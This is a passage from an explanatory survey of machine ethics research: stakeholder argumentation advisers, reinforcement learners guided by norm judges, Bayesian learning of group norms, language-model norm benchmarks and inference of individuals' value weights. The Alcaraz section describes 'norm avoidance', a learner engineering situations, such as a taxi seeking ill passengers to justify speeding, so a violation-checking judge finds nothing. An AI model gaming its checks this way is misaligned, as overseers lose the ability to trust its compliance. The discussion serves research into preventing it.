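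1. It works out each stakeholder's position separately and checks whether the positions conflict.
2. It pools the arguments, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
3. It pools the norms, so that a single argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
4. It applies rules about which stakeholder has priority in which circumstances.

The main example is a smart speaker that records signs of a threat to many lives. The user's norms are to protect privacy and report grave threats. The manufacturer wants to collect data without permission when there is danger, and the law requires the manufacturer to comply with it. After the second step, the speaker still has to either protect privacy or collect data and report the threat.

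The third step leaves the speaker with three incompatible sets of duties. One of the manufacturer's norms counts being registered in Norway as doing business there, and one of the law's norms requires companies doing business in Norway to follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. Together these norms create a duty that neither stakeholder's norms create alone. But if the law instead permits companies in Norway not to protect users' privacy, the third step resolves the conflict, and the speaker should obey the law and report the threat.

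The fourth step uses rules such as "the law takes priority over the user if there is a critical danger, and the user over the law if there isn't". Someone has to supply these rules too, and stakeholders have to submit their norms in advance. The adviser can only deal with sensitive situations that someone has foreseen, so designers might as well decide those cases themselves before they sell the device. Liao, Pardo and colleagues reply, in a short summary of *The Jiminy Advisor*, that stakeholders change during a device's life. If their norms are stored separately, designers can add or remove a stakeholder, and people can see who supported which decision.

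Jiminy's models have a different purpose from Robin's model of Little John. They record what each stakeholder wants the device to do, which may differ from how the stakeholder behaves. A manufacturer could submit strict privacy norms and break them in its own offices, so these norms would be a poor basis for predicting its behavior.

### Words, degrees and missing information

Both approaches assume a shared vocabulary. In the judgement process, all the agents use the same list of values and verdicts. In Jiminy, the stakeholders share a language and agree on which statements contradict each other, though they can still disagree about whether, for example, a conversation counts as blasphemy. But a judge can't consider a value that isn't on its list. If a visitor fetches the tablets out of filial duty, and the robot's list contains only honesty, kindness and obedience, the robot has to classify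 the motive as one of those or ignore it. Even with a shared list, people may mean different things by the same value.

The 2016 model also has no degrees of rightness. In the Robin Hood program, an agent is unethical if it does anything other than what the judge would have chosen. Friar Tuck would get the same label for waiting quietly as Prince John would for robbing Paul. Cointe and colleagues planned to add a measure of how far an action falls short. The image score partly fills this gap by measuring how often an agent falls short, but it reflects how badly only if the designer includes the harm in the weights.

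The most serious problem is how the judge gets its information, which Cointe and colleagues leave outside the scope of their paper. In their demonstration, Robin knows what Little John believes because the programmers supplied that information. A real judge could ask, but the other agent may be unable or unwilling to answer, so Boissier and colleagues conclude that a model of another's ethics must be based on observation. For Jiminy, stakeholders could fill in a table of situations and decisions, or choose between options in scenarios on a website. Liao and colleagues note that such a table must stay small.

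People may also have reasons to keep their norms private. Liao and colleagues consider it an advantage that others can inspect the norms a stakeholder submits. But in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) warns that stored models of stakeholders can reveal sensitive information. Stakeholders who worry about this may withhold their real arguments, and the adviser would then reason from an incomplete model.

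Checking whether such a system works is also hard. Nallur finds no agreed way to validate machine ethics, and reports that researchers often just check whether a program resolves a well-known dilemma in a particular way. Testing a program that judges others is harder still, because the tester needs to know the judged agent's real ethics. The researchers easily knew Little John's ethics because they wrote them themselves.

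Logical rules also work poorly in situations nobody foresaw and for actions whose results are uncertain. One response is to have symbolic judges train an agent through reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which behaviour brings the most reward. Alcaraz describes an earlier system, AJAR, in which each judge assesses the agent's actions against one moral value. The system converts the verdicts into numbers and combines them with the reward for the agent's main task. The agent can then apply what it has learned in situations that no rule covers.

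But a learner trained this way may still choose an action judged immoral if the task reward is high enough. Alcaraz finds this acceptable for ethical compromises, but not for norms that people treat as obligations. The judges also work separately, so none accounts for possible conflicts between values.

Alcaraz's new system, π-NoCCHIO, combines AJAR's judges with Jiminy-style arguments and a learning method that prioritises obeying norms over completing the task. Advisers representing the stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the learner trains on the result. Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi, with norms such as a ban on speeding. A separate algorithm, ARIA, uses records of behaviour to find the exceptions to a norm, so designers don't have to write them all by hand. Someone still has to give ARIA the norm, and learning a group's norms from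 observation is a separate problem.

A learning agent can exploit exceptions to a norm by bringing about a situation in which the norm no longer applies. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. For example, a taxi that may speed only when a passenger is ill might learn to seek out ill passengers, and a judge that looked only for violations would find none. Alcaraz doubts that writing norms more carefully would be enough to prevent this, and the thesis proposes ways to reduce it in reinforcement learning.

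These systems help a machine follow other people's norms, but they may make the machine harder to judge. After training, the learner acts on a policy, which determines what it does in each situation but contains no list of values or principles for another agent to load. Alcaraz warns that learning by trial and error gives no guarantee of what exactly a system has learned. Another agent could read the norms that the advisers used in training, but it would have to watch the learner to see whether it follows them.

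## How can an agent learn a group's rules by watching it?

A person has to enter the norms before the Robin Hood program or the Jiminy adviser can reason about them. A newcomer to a village rarely gets a list of the rules and has to learn them by watching. Oldenburg and Tan built software agents that learn norms this way (*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, 2024).

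The newcomer assumes that most of the others share some set of norms while pursuing their own desires, but it doesn't know which norms. It has a fair idea of what the others want, so it can notice when they pass up something good. If a hungry person walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, a rule against taking them would explain why. Walking past a heap of stones is no evidence of a rule about stones, because the person had no desire for them anyway.

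### Eight people walk past an orchard

Take an invented example. A newcomer is considering the norm "do not take apples on others' land" and starts by giving it a probability of 0.05. It expects each passer-by to leave the apples with probability 0.9 if the village has this norm, and 0.4 if it doesn't, since some people aren't hungry. After each person who leaves the apples, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *p* into a new one:

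new belief = 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*))

| People who have left the apples | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.97 |

If the newcomer accepts a norm once its belief reaches 0.95, it accepts this one after the eighth passer-by. Then a ninth person takes an apple, which had a probability of 0.1 under the norm and 0.6 without it, so the newcomer's belief drops to 0.85. One theft doesn't refute the norm, because people sometimes break rules. If the next two people leave the apples, the belief rises back to 0.97.

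Evidence for a norm builds up much more slowly when people have little reason to break it. If the apples were sour and people without the norm left them 80% of the time, the newcomer would have to watch fifty people instead of eight.

### How the program represents norms

Oldenburg and Tan use two kinds of norm. A prohibition ⟨Prohib, Post⟩ consists of an action and a result that the action must not have:

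⟨move to cell *c*, cell *c* holds apples and is on someone else's land⟩

An obligation ⟨Pre, Post, τ⟩ consists of a situation that triggers a duty, what the agent must then achieve, and the number of steps it has:

⟨you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, you have cleaned the river, 20 steps⟩

An agent that believes in a norm incurs a cost for breaking it, even if nobody punishes it. When it considers an action, it subtracts the expected cost from the reward:

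adjusted reward = own reward − sum of (belief in the norm × cost of breaking it)

The sum covers every norm that the action would break. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and the penalty for breaking the orchard norm is 5. When the newcomer's belief in the norm is 0.05, the expected penalty is only 0.25, so the newcomer takes an apple. After two people have left the apples, its belief is 0.21 and the expected penalty is 1.05, so the newcomer leaves them too.

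The program calculates probabilities like the 0.9 and 0.4 in the example by planning. For each candidate norm, the newcomer works out how good each action would be for another agent that wants apples and obeys that norm, then assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely. For example, an agent that thinks only about the next step and can either take an apple worth 1 or leave it will leave it 27% of the time if there is no norm. If taking the apple breaks a norm and carries a penalty of 1, the two options are equally good, so the agent leaves it 50% of the time. This resembles the simulation theory of mind, since the newcomer predicts others with its own planner, but the simulated agent follows a norm that the newcomer may not yet accept.

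Two simplifications keep the computation manageable. The newcomer assumes everyone else is certain about the norms, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes. It also updates its belief in each norm separately, because the 68 candidate norms in the experiment can form about 300 billion billion combinations, far too many to compare.

### Five norms among sixty-eight

The researchers tested the method in an environment they built with Melting Pot, DeepMind's simulator for groups of agents. Agents gain reward by eating apples, which grow back faster where there are more of them and more slowly as a nearby river gets polluted. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Three experienced agents followed five norms, including the orchard prohibition, the cleaner's duty and a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. A newcomer spent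 300 steps among them. It started with a belief of 0.05 in each candidate norm and accepted a norm when that belief reached 0.95. The researchers ran the experiment 13 times.

By the end, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the norms in force, on average (its recall). But only 32% of the norms it accepted were in force (its precision). It had therefore accepted about thirteen norms, of which roughly four were real. With more time it found more of the real norms, but its list became less reliable:

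| Share of the 300 steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.83 |

When the experienced agents followed only one norm, the final precision was 0.06.

Oldenburg and Tan compare their method's 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms as habits, without explicit rules. The method is faster partly because its list of candidate norms included all five real ones from the start.

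### Why the newcomer learned too much

The newcomer missed one real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, which made the duty hard to fulfil, and the newcomer often concluded that the farmer had no such duty. Its belief in the norm averaged only 0.4 at the end. People usually understand that a duty can exist even when it is hard to fulfil, as when a tenant owes rent but can't find the landlord.

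In most of its errors, the newcomer inferred a norm that didn't exist. In some runs it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it didn't get that dirty, and the newcomer mistook the lack of movement in those conditions for a prohibition. A care robot that never saw a visitor open the top cupboard could likewise conclude that visitors aren't allowed to, when the real reason is that none of them can reach it.

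The newcomer also learned overlapping rules together. A cleaner who must clean the river once it is 30% dirty will also clean it at 40%, so the same behaviour supports both rules. The newcomer judges each rule separately, whereas a learner that compared whole sets of rules could recognise that the 30% rule is enough to explain the cleaning. The extra cleaning rules lower the precision score but do little harm, since anyone who obeys the 30% rule also obeys the 40% rule. The imaginary ban on moving is worse, because it would make the newcomer stand still just when somebody needs to go and clean the river.

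### Passing norms on, and inventing useless ones

Norms last only if new members learn them before the old members leave. Oldenburg and Tan tested this with six agents, two in each role, three of whom were experienced at the start. They replaced each agent at the end of its life with a novice that had little belief in any norm. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps. Duties survived much less well, and even life spans of 600 steps didn't reliably preserve them. A novice could learn the ban from all five other agents, but a young cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the older cleaner.

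In another experiment, three learners started without any shared norms. They tried norms out, took each other's behaviour as evidence, and came to agree on some. In eight of the 13 runs, they agreed on a useful one, a duty for egalitarians to clean the river. But the ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty emerged just as often, and in six runs they agreed that nobody may move while facing east. When one agent obeys such a rule, the others take that as evidence that the rule exists, and the built-in penalty for breaking it keeps everyone obeying.

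A modeller should include a group's rules even if they are useless. If everyone in a village refuses to move while facing east, a model that omits this rule will predict their movements badly.

### Acting on a norm that may not exist

The formula for adjusted reward weighs each norm by its probability, but doing this exactly requires planning for every possible set of norms. Oldenburg and Tan used two simpler methods. In thresholding, the agent obeys every norm it considers at least 95% likely and ignores the rest. In sampling, it picks norms at random according to their probabilities, obeys them for a while and then picks again. The newcomer in the first experiment used thresholding, while the generations and the three learners used sampling.

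Thresholding makes an agent consistent. Once its belief in the orchard norm reaches 0.97, it always leaves the apples, whereas a sampler would ignore the norm about three times in a hundred. Oldenburg and Tan suggest thresholding where violations do serious harm. But with a threshold of 0.95, the newcomer keeps taking apples until the eighth passer-by, although with a penalty of 5 for a violation it should have stopped after the second. A robot in someone's home would do better with a threshold that depends on how bad a violation would be and how much the robot loses by obeying a rule that doesn't exist.

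Sampling lets a group discover norms, because agents sometimes act on rules they aren't sure exist, but it works badly for long tasks. In the experiment with generations, agents sampled new norms every ten steps, so one on its way to clean the river could drop the duty and go back to eating apples. The others then had less evidence that the duty existed, which may be one reason the duties disappeared.

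An agent that only wants to predict what others will do needs neither method. If it believes with probability 0.85 that the orchard norm exists, it can average over both possibilities and predict that the next passer-by will leave the apples with probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.4, or about 0.83.

### Language models as newcomers

Oldenburg and Tan's agents don't punish each other, but people in real groups do, for example by frowning, complaining or no longer answering. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses the term "normative competence" for the ability to detect such sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested language models for this ability.

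*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated café, shop or cinema with a hidden rule, such as that everyone must leave by the left door. A red X marks anyone who breaks it. The 50 rules are arbitrary so that models can't know them from training. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer must complete new tasks without breaking the rule. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, did this in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when given the rule, so its main difficulty was finding the rule. The best human performance on each rule averaged 88%.

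The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly anything from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It then observed 173 such moves that nobody penalised, but revised this belief only after it was penalised for a move of its own. A Bayesian learner using the numbers from the orchard example would have lowered its belief in the rule from 0.95 to 0.35 after two unpunished moves. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian learner, because it starts with a list of candidate rules, while a language model has to come up with the rule itself.

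In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found a weakness that resembles overlearning. A newcomer joined a debate among AI agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm, such as including a smiley. Some of the agents also had harmless habits, and the newcomer copied these along with the norm. The researchers then limited its replies to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer kept copying, and in the strongest set-up its accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when it has a downside for them.

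A model's own habits can also interfere with learning a group's rules. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed six models in simulated group chats with opposite hidden norms, such as first names in one chat and formal titles in another. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer repeat mistakes if they had seen more examples of the norm before their first mistake. The four open-weight models showed no clear effect. Across all six, compliance was 99% in informal groups but only 64% in formal ones, so a test with only informal groups would have overstated how well the models learn.

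### Where candidate norms come from

Oldenburg and Tan generated their 68 candidates by combining features of the game, such as dirt levels and roles. Nobody could list the possible norms of a real household this way. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could supply the starting beliefs, and there is evidence that models know common norms well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings by 555 Americans of how appropriate 555 everyday behaviours are, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models beat at least 96% of participants. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers asked them to predict the average but asked people only for their own view.

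The models still made some large mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people gave it 6.43. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes, so a robot can't rely on a second model to correct the first.

A Bayesian learner can usually correct a wrong starting belief by watching more people. If a language model gave the orchard norm a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the newcomer would accept it after watching four people instead of eight. At 0.001, the newcomer would need to watch thirteen. But if the model left the norm off its list of candidates, the newcomer would never accept it, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. A language model is therefore most useful for proposing many candidates, including odd ones, and the learner can rule most of them out by watching how people behave.

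### When the others don't share one set of norms

Suppose half the village never takes a neighbour's apples and the other half sees nothing wrong with it. With the numbers from the orchard example, about 70% of passers-by leave the apples, and the evidence for and against the norm almost cancels out. The newcomer's belief swings up and down for a long time, but it slowly approaches certainty that the whole village has the norm, although half of it doesn't. If only 40% of the village never took apples, the newcomer's belief in the norm would fall towards zero instead, although many villagers would be angry about a theft.

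The newcomer could keep separate beliefs for each group, but most people belong to several. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) sketches a model in which each person has a weight for every group, based on how far they belong to it, that determines how strongly the group's norms influence them. A nurse visiting the patient as a niece, for example, would be influenced by both the hospital's rules about tablets and the family's. A modeller would then have to infer the weights as well as the norms.

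Groups also change their rules. After a hundred people have left the apples alone, the newcomer would have to see 44 thefts in a row before its belief in the rule fell below one half. Giving recent behaviour more weight, as the stock traders' image scores could do, would let it notice the change sooner.

The method also assumes that people weigh a norm against what they want. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose instead that people follow norms by completing familiar patterns, and their theory needs no rewards or preferences. If they are right, a villager may leave the apples without considering eating them. Leaving them would still be evidence of a norm, but the probabilities the newcomer calculates by planning would be inaccurate.

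Everyone in a group may follow a norm without believing in it. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer counts a rule as a norm if everyone complies with it often enough, which would include a fashion. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) classes fashions as descriptive norms, which people follow because they expect others to follow them. Social norms also depend on people's beliefs about what others think they should do.

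That belief about others can be false. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that the vast majority of young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but greatly underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers corrected this belief, the men became more willing to help their wives look for jobs. An observer who had watched these families before the correction might have predicted their behaviour well but misjudged what the men thought was right.

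Groups of language models can get into the same state. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, set up discussions among 20 agents and gave 16 of them a private objection to the policy under discussion. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the objectors went along with the policy in public. The prompts told them that they wanted to fit in, and the scoring counted neutral remarks as going along. But 52% to 92% still went along without the instructions that encouraged conformity.

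Some norms are bad, even if everyone sincerely believes in them. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that norms can be harmful and that people decide when it makes sense to follow one, but their agents can't make that decision. Once an agent believes that the group has a norm, it incurs a penalty for breaking it, so its model of the group's ethics immediately becomes part of its own ethics.

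## How can an agent learn which values a particular person weighs?

Two visitors who accept the same rule about the medicine cupboard may still act differently, because they give different weights to the reasons for and against breaking it. Watching the family for shared rules, as Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer would, can't reveal this difference, so the robot has to learn each visitor's own weights.

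Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this problem into two tasks. The first is to learn what each value means in a particular setting, which they call its grounding. For a driver, sustainability might mean burning little fuel. The second is to learn how much a particular person cares about each value. They assume that people in a society roughly agree on the groundings but differ in their weights, so an agent can do the first task once for the whole society and the second for each person.

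A grounding function gives every option *e* one score per value:

G(*e*) = (A₁(*e*), …, Aₘ(*e*))

Here A₁(*e*) measures how far the option serves the first value, and so on up to the last of the *m* values. A person's value system is their ranking of the options, all values considered. A value system function gives each option a single number that reproduces this ranking. In the experiments it is a weighted sum:

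V(*e*) = w₁A₁(*e*) + … + wₘAₘ(*e*)

The weights can be zero but not negative, so the model can't represent someone who wants a value defeated. The modeller also needs a list of the relevant values before it starts.

### A choice between two routes

The paper's example is a driver who can go through the city centre or take the highway. The scores measure the time and fuel used, so a number closer to zero is better.

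| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver gives efficiency double weight, and the city route is faster, but the highway is still the better choice because it saves so much fuel. A model that compared routes on the most important value first, and used the others only to break ties, would select the city route.

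Suppose the modeller sees the driver take the highway but doesn't know the weights. The highway is worse by 0.3 on efficiency and better by 0.8 on sustainability. If efficiency weighs *w* times as much as sustainability, the driver prefers the highway whenever 0.3*w* is less than 0.8. The modeller can therefore conclude only that *w* is below about 2.67, which doesn't rule out a driver who cares nothing about efficiency.

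Choices between other routes can narrow the range. If the same driver later picks a route that is better by 0.4 on efficiency and worse by 0.6 on sustainability, *w* must be above 1.5. Seeing the driver repeat the original choice a hundred more times would not narrow the range any further.

The weights also depend on the units. If the modeller measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2, and weights of (1, 1) would give the same totals as before. Saying that someone cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability therefore means little without also giving the grounding.

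### Learning what a value means

To learn a grounding, the modeller collects comparisons from experts who consider one value at a time. Each comparison is a number *y* between 0 and 1 that expresses how much better the first option serves the value than the second:

*y* = exp(A(first)) / (exp(A(first)) + exp(A(second)))

A *y* of 0.5 means the two routes are equally good. With the scores in the table, the city route gets 0.57 against the highway on efficiency and 0.31 on sustainability. A neural network gives each route a score, calculates *y* from those scores, and adjusts the scores until its *y* values match the experts'. Few people could state such decimals directly, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people rate each option on an ordinary scale and software convert the ratings.

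The modeller could instead watch someone who always chooses the option that best serves the value. But if that person always picks the best of three routes, the modeller doesn't learn how the other two compare.

The size of each difference matters as well as its direction. Suppose the network estimated that the city route was better on efficiency by 0.5 instead of 0.3. It would still rank the two routes correctly on efficiency. But for the driver with weights (2, 1), the difference would count for 1.0, more than the 0.8 that the highway saves on fuel, so the network would predict the wrong route.

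The paper proves that this error disappears under ideal conditions. If the network fits the experts' answers perfectly, and a chain of comparisons connects every option to every other, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which cancels out in any comparison. The proof covers only options that the experts compared, so the network has to generalise to the rest.

### Learning a person's weights

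For the second task, the modeller watches trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, such as all the turns on a drive across town. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward someone pursues from the way they behave:

1. Start with a guess at the person's weights.
2. Work out how an agent with those weights would behave.
3. Compare how often this simulated agent and the real person take each action in each situation.
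4. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference, and repeat.

With a weighted sum, the adjustment comes down to a simple rule:

new weight = old weight + step size × (how far the person's behaviour serves the value − how far the simulated behaviour does)

If the real driver burns less fuel than the simulated one, the weight on sustainability goes up.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps on a simulated fire in a high-rise building. The two values were professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible regardless of the consequences. Evacuating people from a fierce fire without knowing the state of the building serves proximity but is unprofessional, because it risks the firefighter's life. Six simulated firefighters had weights ranging from all proximity to all professionalism.

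The network learned the groundings from 10,000 comparisons per value. The second step recovered every firefighter's weights to within 0.002. The learned model correctly predicted each firefighter's preference in more than 99% of randomly drawn pairs of action sequences.

The other test used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and ten simulated drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency in different proportions. Here the learned models chose exactly the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties. But some of the weights were wrong:

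| Real weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |

The model gave sustainability about 15% of the weight for the first driver, who didn't care about it. Cars on faster roads used less fuel in this network, so routes that saved time usually saved fuel too. As a result, several sets of weights led to the same trips. The mistake shows up only in the last column, because random pairs include routes that no sensible driver would take.

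An error like this does no harm while the roads stay the same. But if the city opened a slow road that saved a lot of fuel, the model might send the first driver down it. A model used to judge people could do harm sooner, by assuming this driver cares about the environment when they don't. The care robot faces the same problem if the patient always asks for tablets when she is in pain. A visitor who fetches them may care about relieving pain or about doing as the patient asks, and the robot can't tell which until the patient asks for something that would hurt her.

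All the firefighters and drivers were programs. The researchers gave each one a weighted sum and made it act rationally on the result. The drivers always took their best route. The firefighters sometimes chose worse actions, but with the same kind of probabilities that the learning method assumes. The researchers also gave the learner each program's exact probability of taking each action, rather than a few observed trips. The experiments show that the method can find such weights when they exist and the observer has ample evidence. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people often judge by quick intuition instead of adding up scores. They hypothesise that a weighted sum can still represent the resulting choices well enough, and plan to test this on people.

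### Groups of travellers with different values

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, did use people's choices. Its data came from a survey in which 388 Swiss train travellers each chose between two journeys, nine times. The journeys differed in travel time, price, number of changes and how often the trains ran. The researchers assumed that the travellers valued saving time, saving money and comfort, and they defined the grounding of each value themselves. For example, they counted a journey as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains.

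Nine choices reveal little about one person, so the method pools people who choose alike. It assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best match their choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats. It also favours groups that differ clearly, since otherwise it could fit the data best by giving everyone their own group.

A single value system for everybody matched 80.7% of the choices on average, and three value systems matched 84.5%. Averaged over ten runs, the three groups looked like this:

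| Group's main weights | Travellers | Choices matched | On business | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort 0.92 | 262 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 88 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost 0.89 | 38 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |

The software wasn't given the purpose of each trip, so it is encouraging that business travellers tended to fall into the group that saves time and shoppers into the group that saves money. But the same person may pay for the fast train to a meeting on Tuesday and take the cheap one to the shops on Saturday. The groups may therefore partly reflect situations rather than lasting differences between people, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest letting weights vary with context.

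It is also unclear whether the network's comfort score measures comfort. In 28% of the pairs, one journey had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains, and the researchers did not specify which was more comfortable. With a single group, the learned value system consisted almost entirely of comfort. In those pairs, the network may have learned to score whichever journey people picked as the more comfortable one.

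This freedom is useful because the travellers' data recorded only which option was better on each value, not by how much, and with some groundings that fit such data, no weights can reproduce a person's preferences. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) on two values, and a person prefers them in that order. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit that order, giving totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If the third option scored (0.3, 0.7) instead, the options would still rank the same on each value, but no weights would fit, because preferring the first option to the second requires a larger first weight and preferring the second to the third requires a larger second weight.

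The software therefore learns groundings and weights together. When it instead learned the groundings first and the weights afterwards, it matched only 75.0% of the choices. However, adjusting what a value means until people's choices make sense can make people look more consistent than they are.

A network fitted directly to all the travellers' choices, without modelling values, matched about 96% of them. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of a few simple values. A modeller that only needs to sell tickets would do better with that network. The value model is useful when the modeller has to explain or judge a choice, or say how two travellers differ.

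*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the grouping to sequences of actions, again with simulated people. The older method, learning from a fixed set of comparisons, predicted 91.5% of the preferences of 15 simulated firefighters. But agents trained to act on the learned values behaved incompetently, because the comparisons hadn't covered the situations the agents got into.

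The new method keeps collecting comparisons while it learns, using behaviour that its own agents produce. It predicted 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences, and its agents came close to the best possible behaviour. The 15 firefighters had five different value systems, and the method found four groups in eight of the ten runs and five in the other two. In a harder test with a simulated car, it predicted 90.8% of preferences but ranked journeys by comfort correctly only about 75% of the time. A robot that learns someone's values to act for them should probably try out its conclusions on that person early rather than rely on predictions of their past choices.

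### A person's own values and the norms they copy

These methods treat everything a person does as evidence of their values, but people also do things because others expect them to. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tried to separate values from these expectations in the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000, and offers the rest to a responder. If the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. A proposer who demands only 600 may care about fairness, or may have learned that responders in this group reject higher demands.

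The simulated proposers in this study combine two demands:

demand = *k* × (demand their values favour) + (1 − *k*) × (demand the norm suggests)

The weight *k* is a number between 0 and 1. The first demand depends on how much more the proposer cares about wealth than about fairness (an equal split). The second is halfway between the highest demand that responders have accepted and the lowest they have rejected.

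Suppose responders have accepted a demand of 550 and rejected one of 650, so the norm is 600. A proposer who would demand 800 based on values alone, and who gives values and norm equal weight, demands 700. A greedier proposer, who would demand 900 based on values alone but gives values a weight of one third and the norm two thirds, also demands 700. If a responder now accepts 700, the norm rises to 675 and their demands differ, with the first proposer demanding about 738 and the second 750.

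Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues searched all 19,392 combinations of the two unknown numbers for those that best fitted a proposer's demands. When the search used data from only one to four rounds, an average of 69 combinations fitted equally well. After ten rounds, it produced a single answer for only 57.4% of the proposers.

They then let the modeller ask questions in two ways. In the first, it played extra rounds as the responder, accepting or rejecting demands to push the norm to new levels. This raised the share of single answers to 86.7% and took about eight extra rounds. In the second, it asked what the proposer would demand next if the responder had given the opposite reply to a particular past demand. This reached 83.5% with fewer than two questions on average. A simulated proposer answers such questions perfectly, but a real person would have to imagine a different past and work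 out what would have seemed normal in it.

The modeller also had the exact formula behind the demands, which nobody has for real people. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour can't reveal what someone wants without some assumption about how they decide. Here that assumption was correct, but the modeller still left many cases open, even with only two values and one norm.

The distinction matters most when people join a different group. If the proposer moves to a town where responders accept 800, they will change the copied part of the demand but keep the part that comes from values. A care robot that has seen a visitor only in a strict household can't tell whether the visitor leaves the tablets alone out of caution or because of the house rule. It would learn more from seeing the visitor once in a household without the rule than from another month in this one.

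### When people mean different things by the same value

Learning one grounding for everybody works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this assumption is realistic in fields such as medicine, where professionals have largely agreed on what autonomy or doing good to a patient involves. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

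An agent may know that a person values fairness without knowing what that person means by it. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) gives an example from the design of uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. A community that supported older people rejected this idea because older people mostly ask for help and don't volunteer. To this community, fairness meant sharing the workload equally among the volunteers.

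Using the wrong grounding leads to false conclusions about how much weight people give to their values. Suppose an elderly man asks for help ten times and never offers any, and the volunteers take turns helping him. A modeller with the single mothers' grounding would see the volunteers as repeatedly rewarding unfairness, and infer that they care little about fairness. But they may be taking turns because they care about it a great deal.

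Osman and d'Inverno store the different meanings of a value side by side in a hierarchy. An abstract value such as fairness is at the top, more specific ideas such as balanced give and take are below it, and at the bottom are properties that software can check, such as whether a member has asked for help more often than they offered it. Each idea has an importance between −1 and 1, and a general idea's importance is the average importance of the specific ideas below it. A negative number means the person opposes the value, which a non-negative weight can't express.

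The hierarchy lets a modeller record that two communities share a value but understand it differently. But the average at the top can mislead. Someone who cares intensely about equal workloads (1) and not at all about give and take (0) gets 0.5 for fairness, the same as someone with a mild interest in both. The lower levels are more useful for predicting what people will do.

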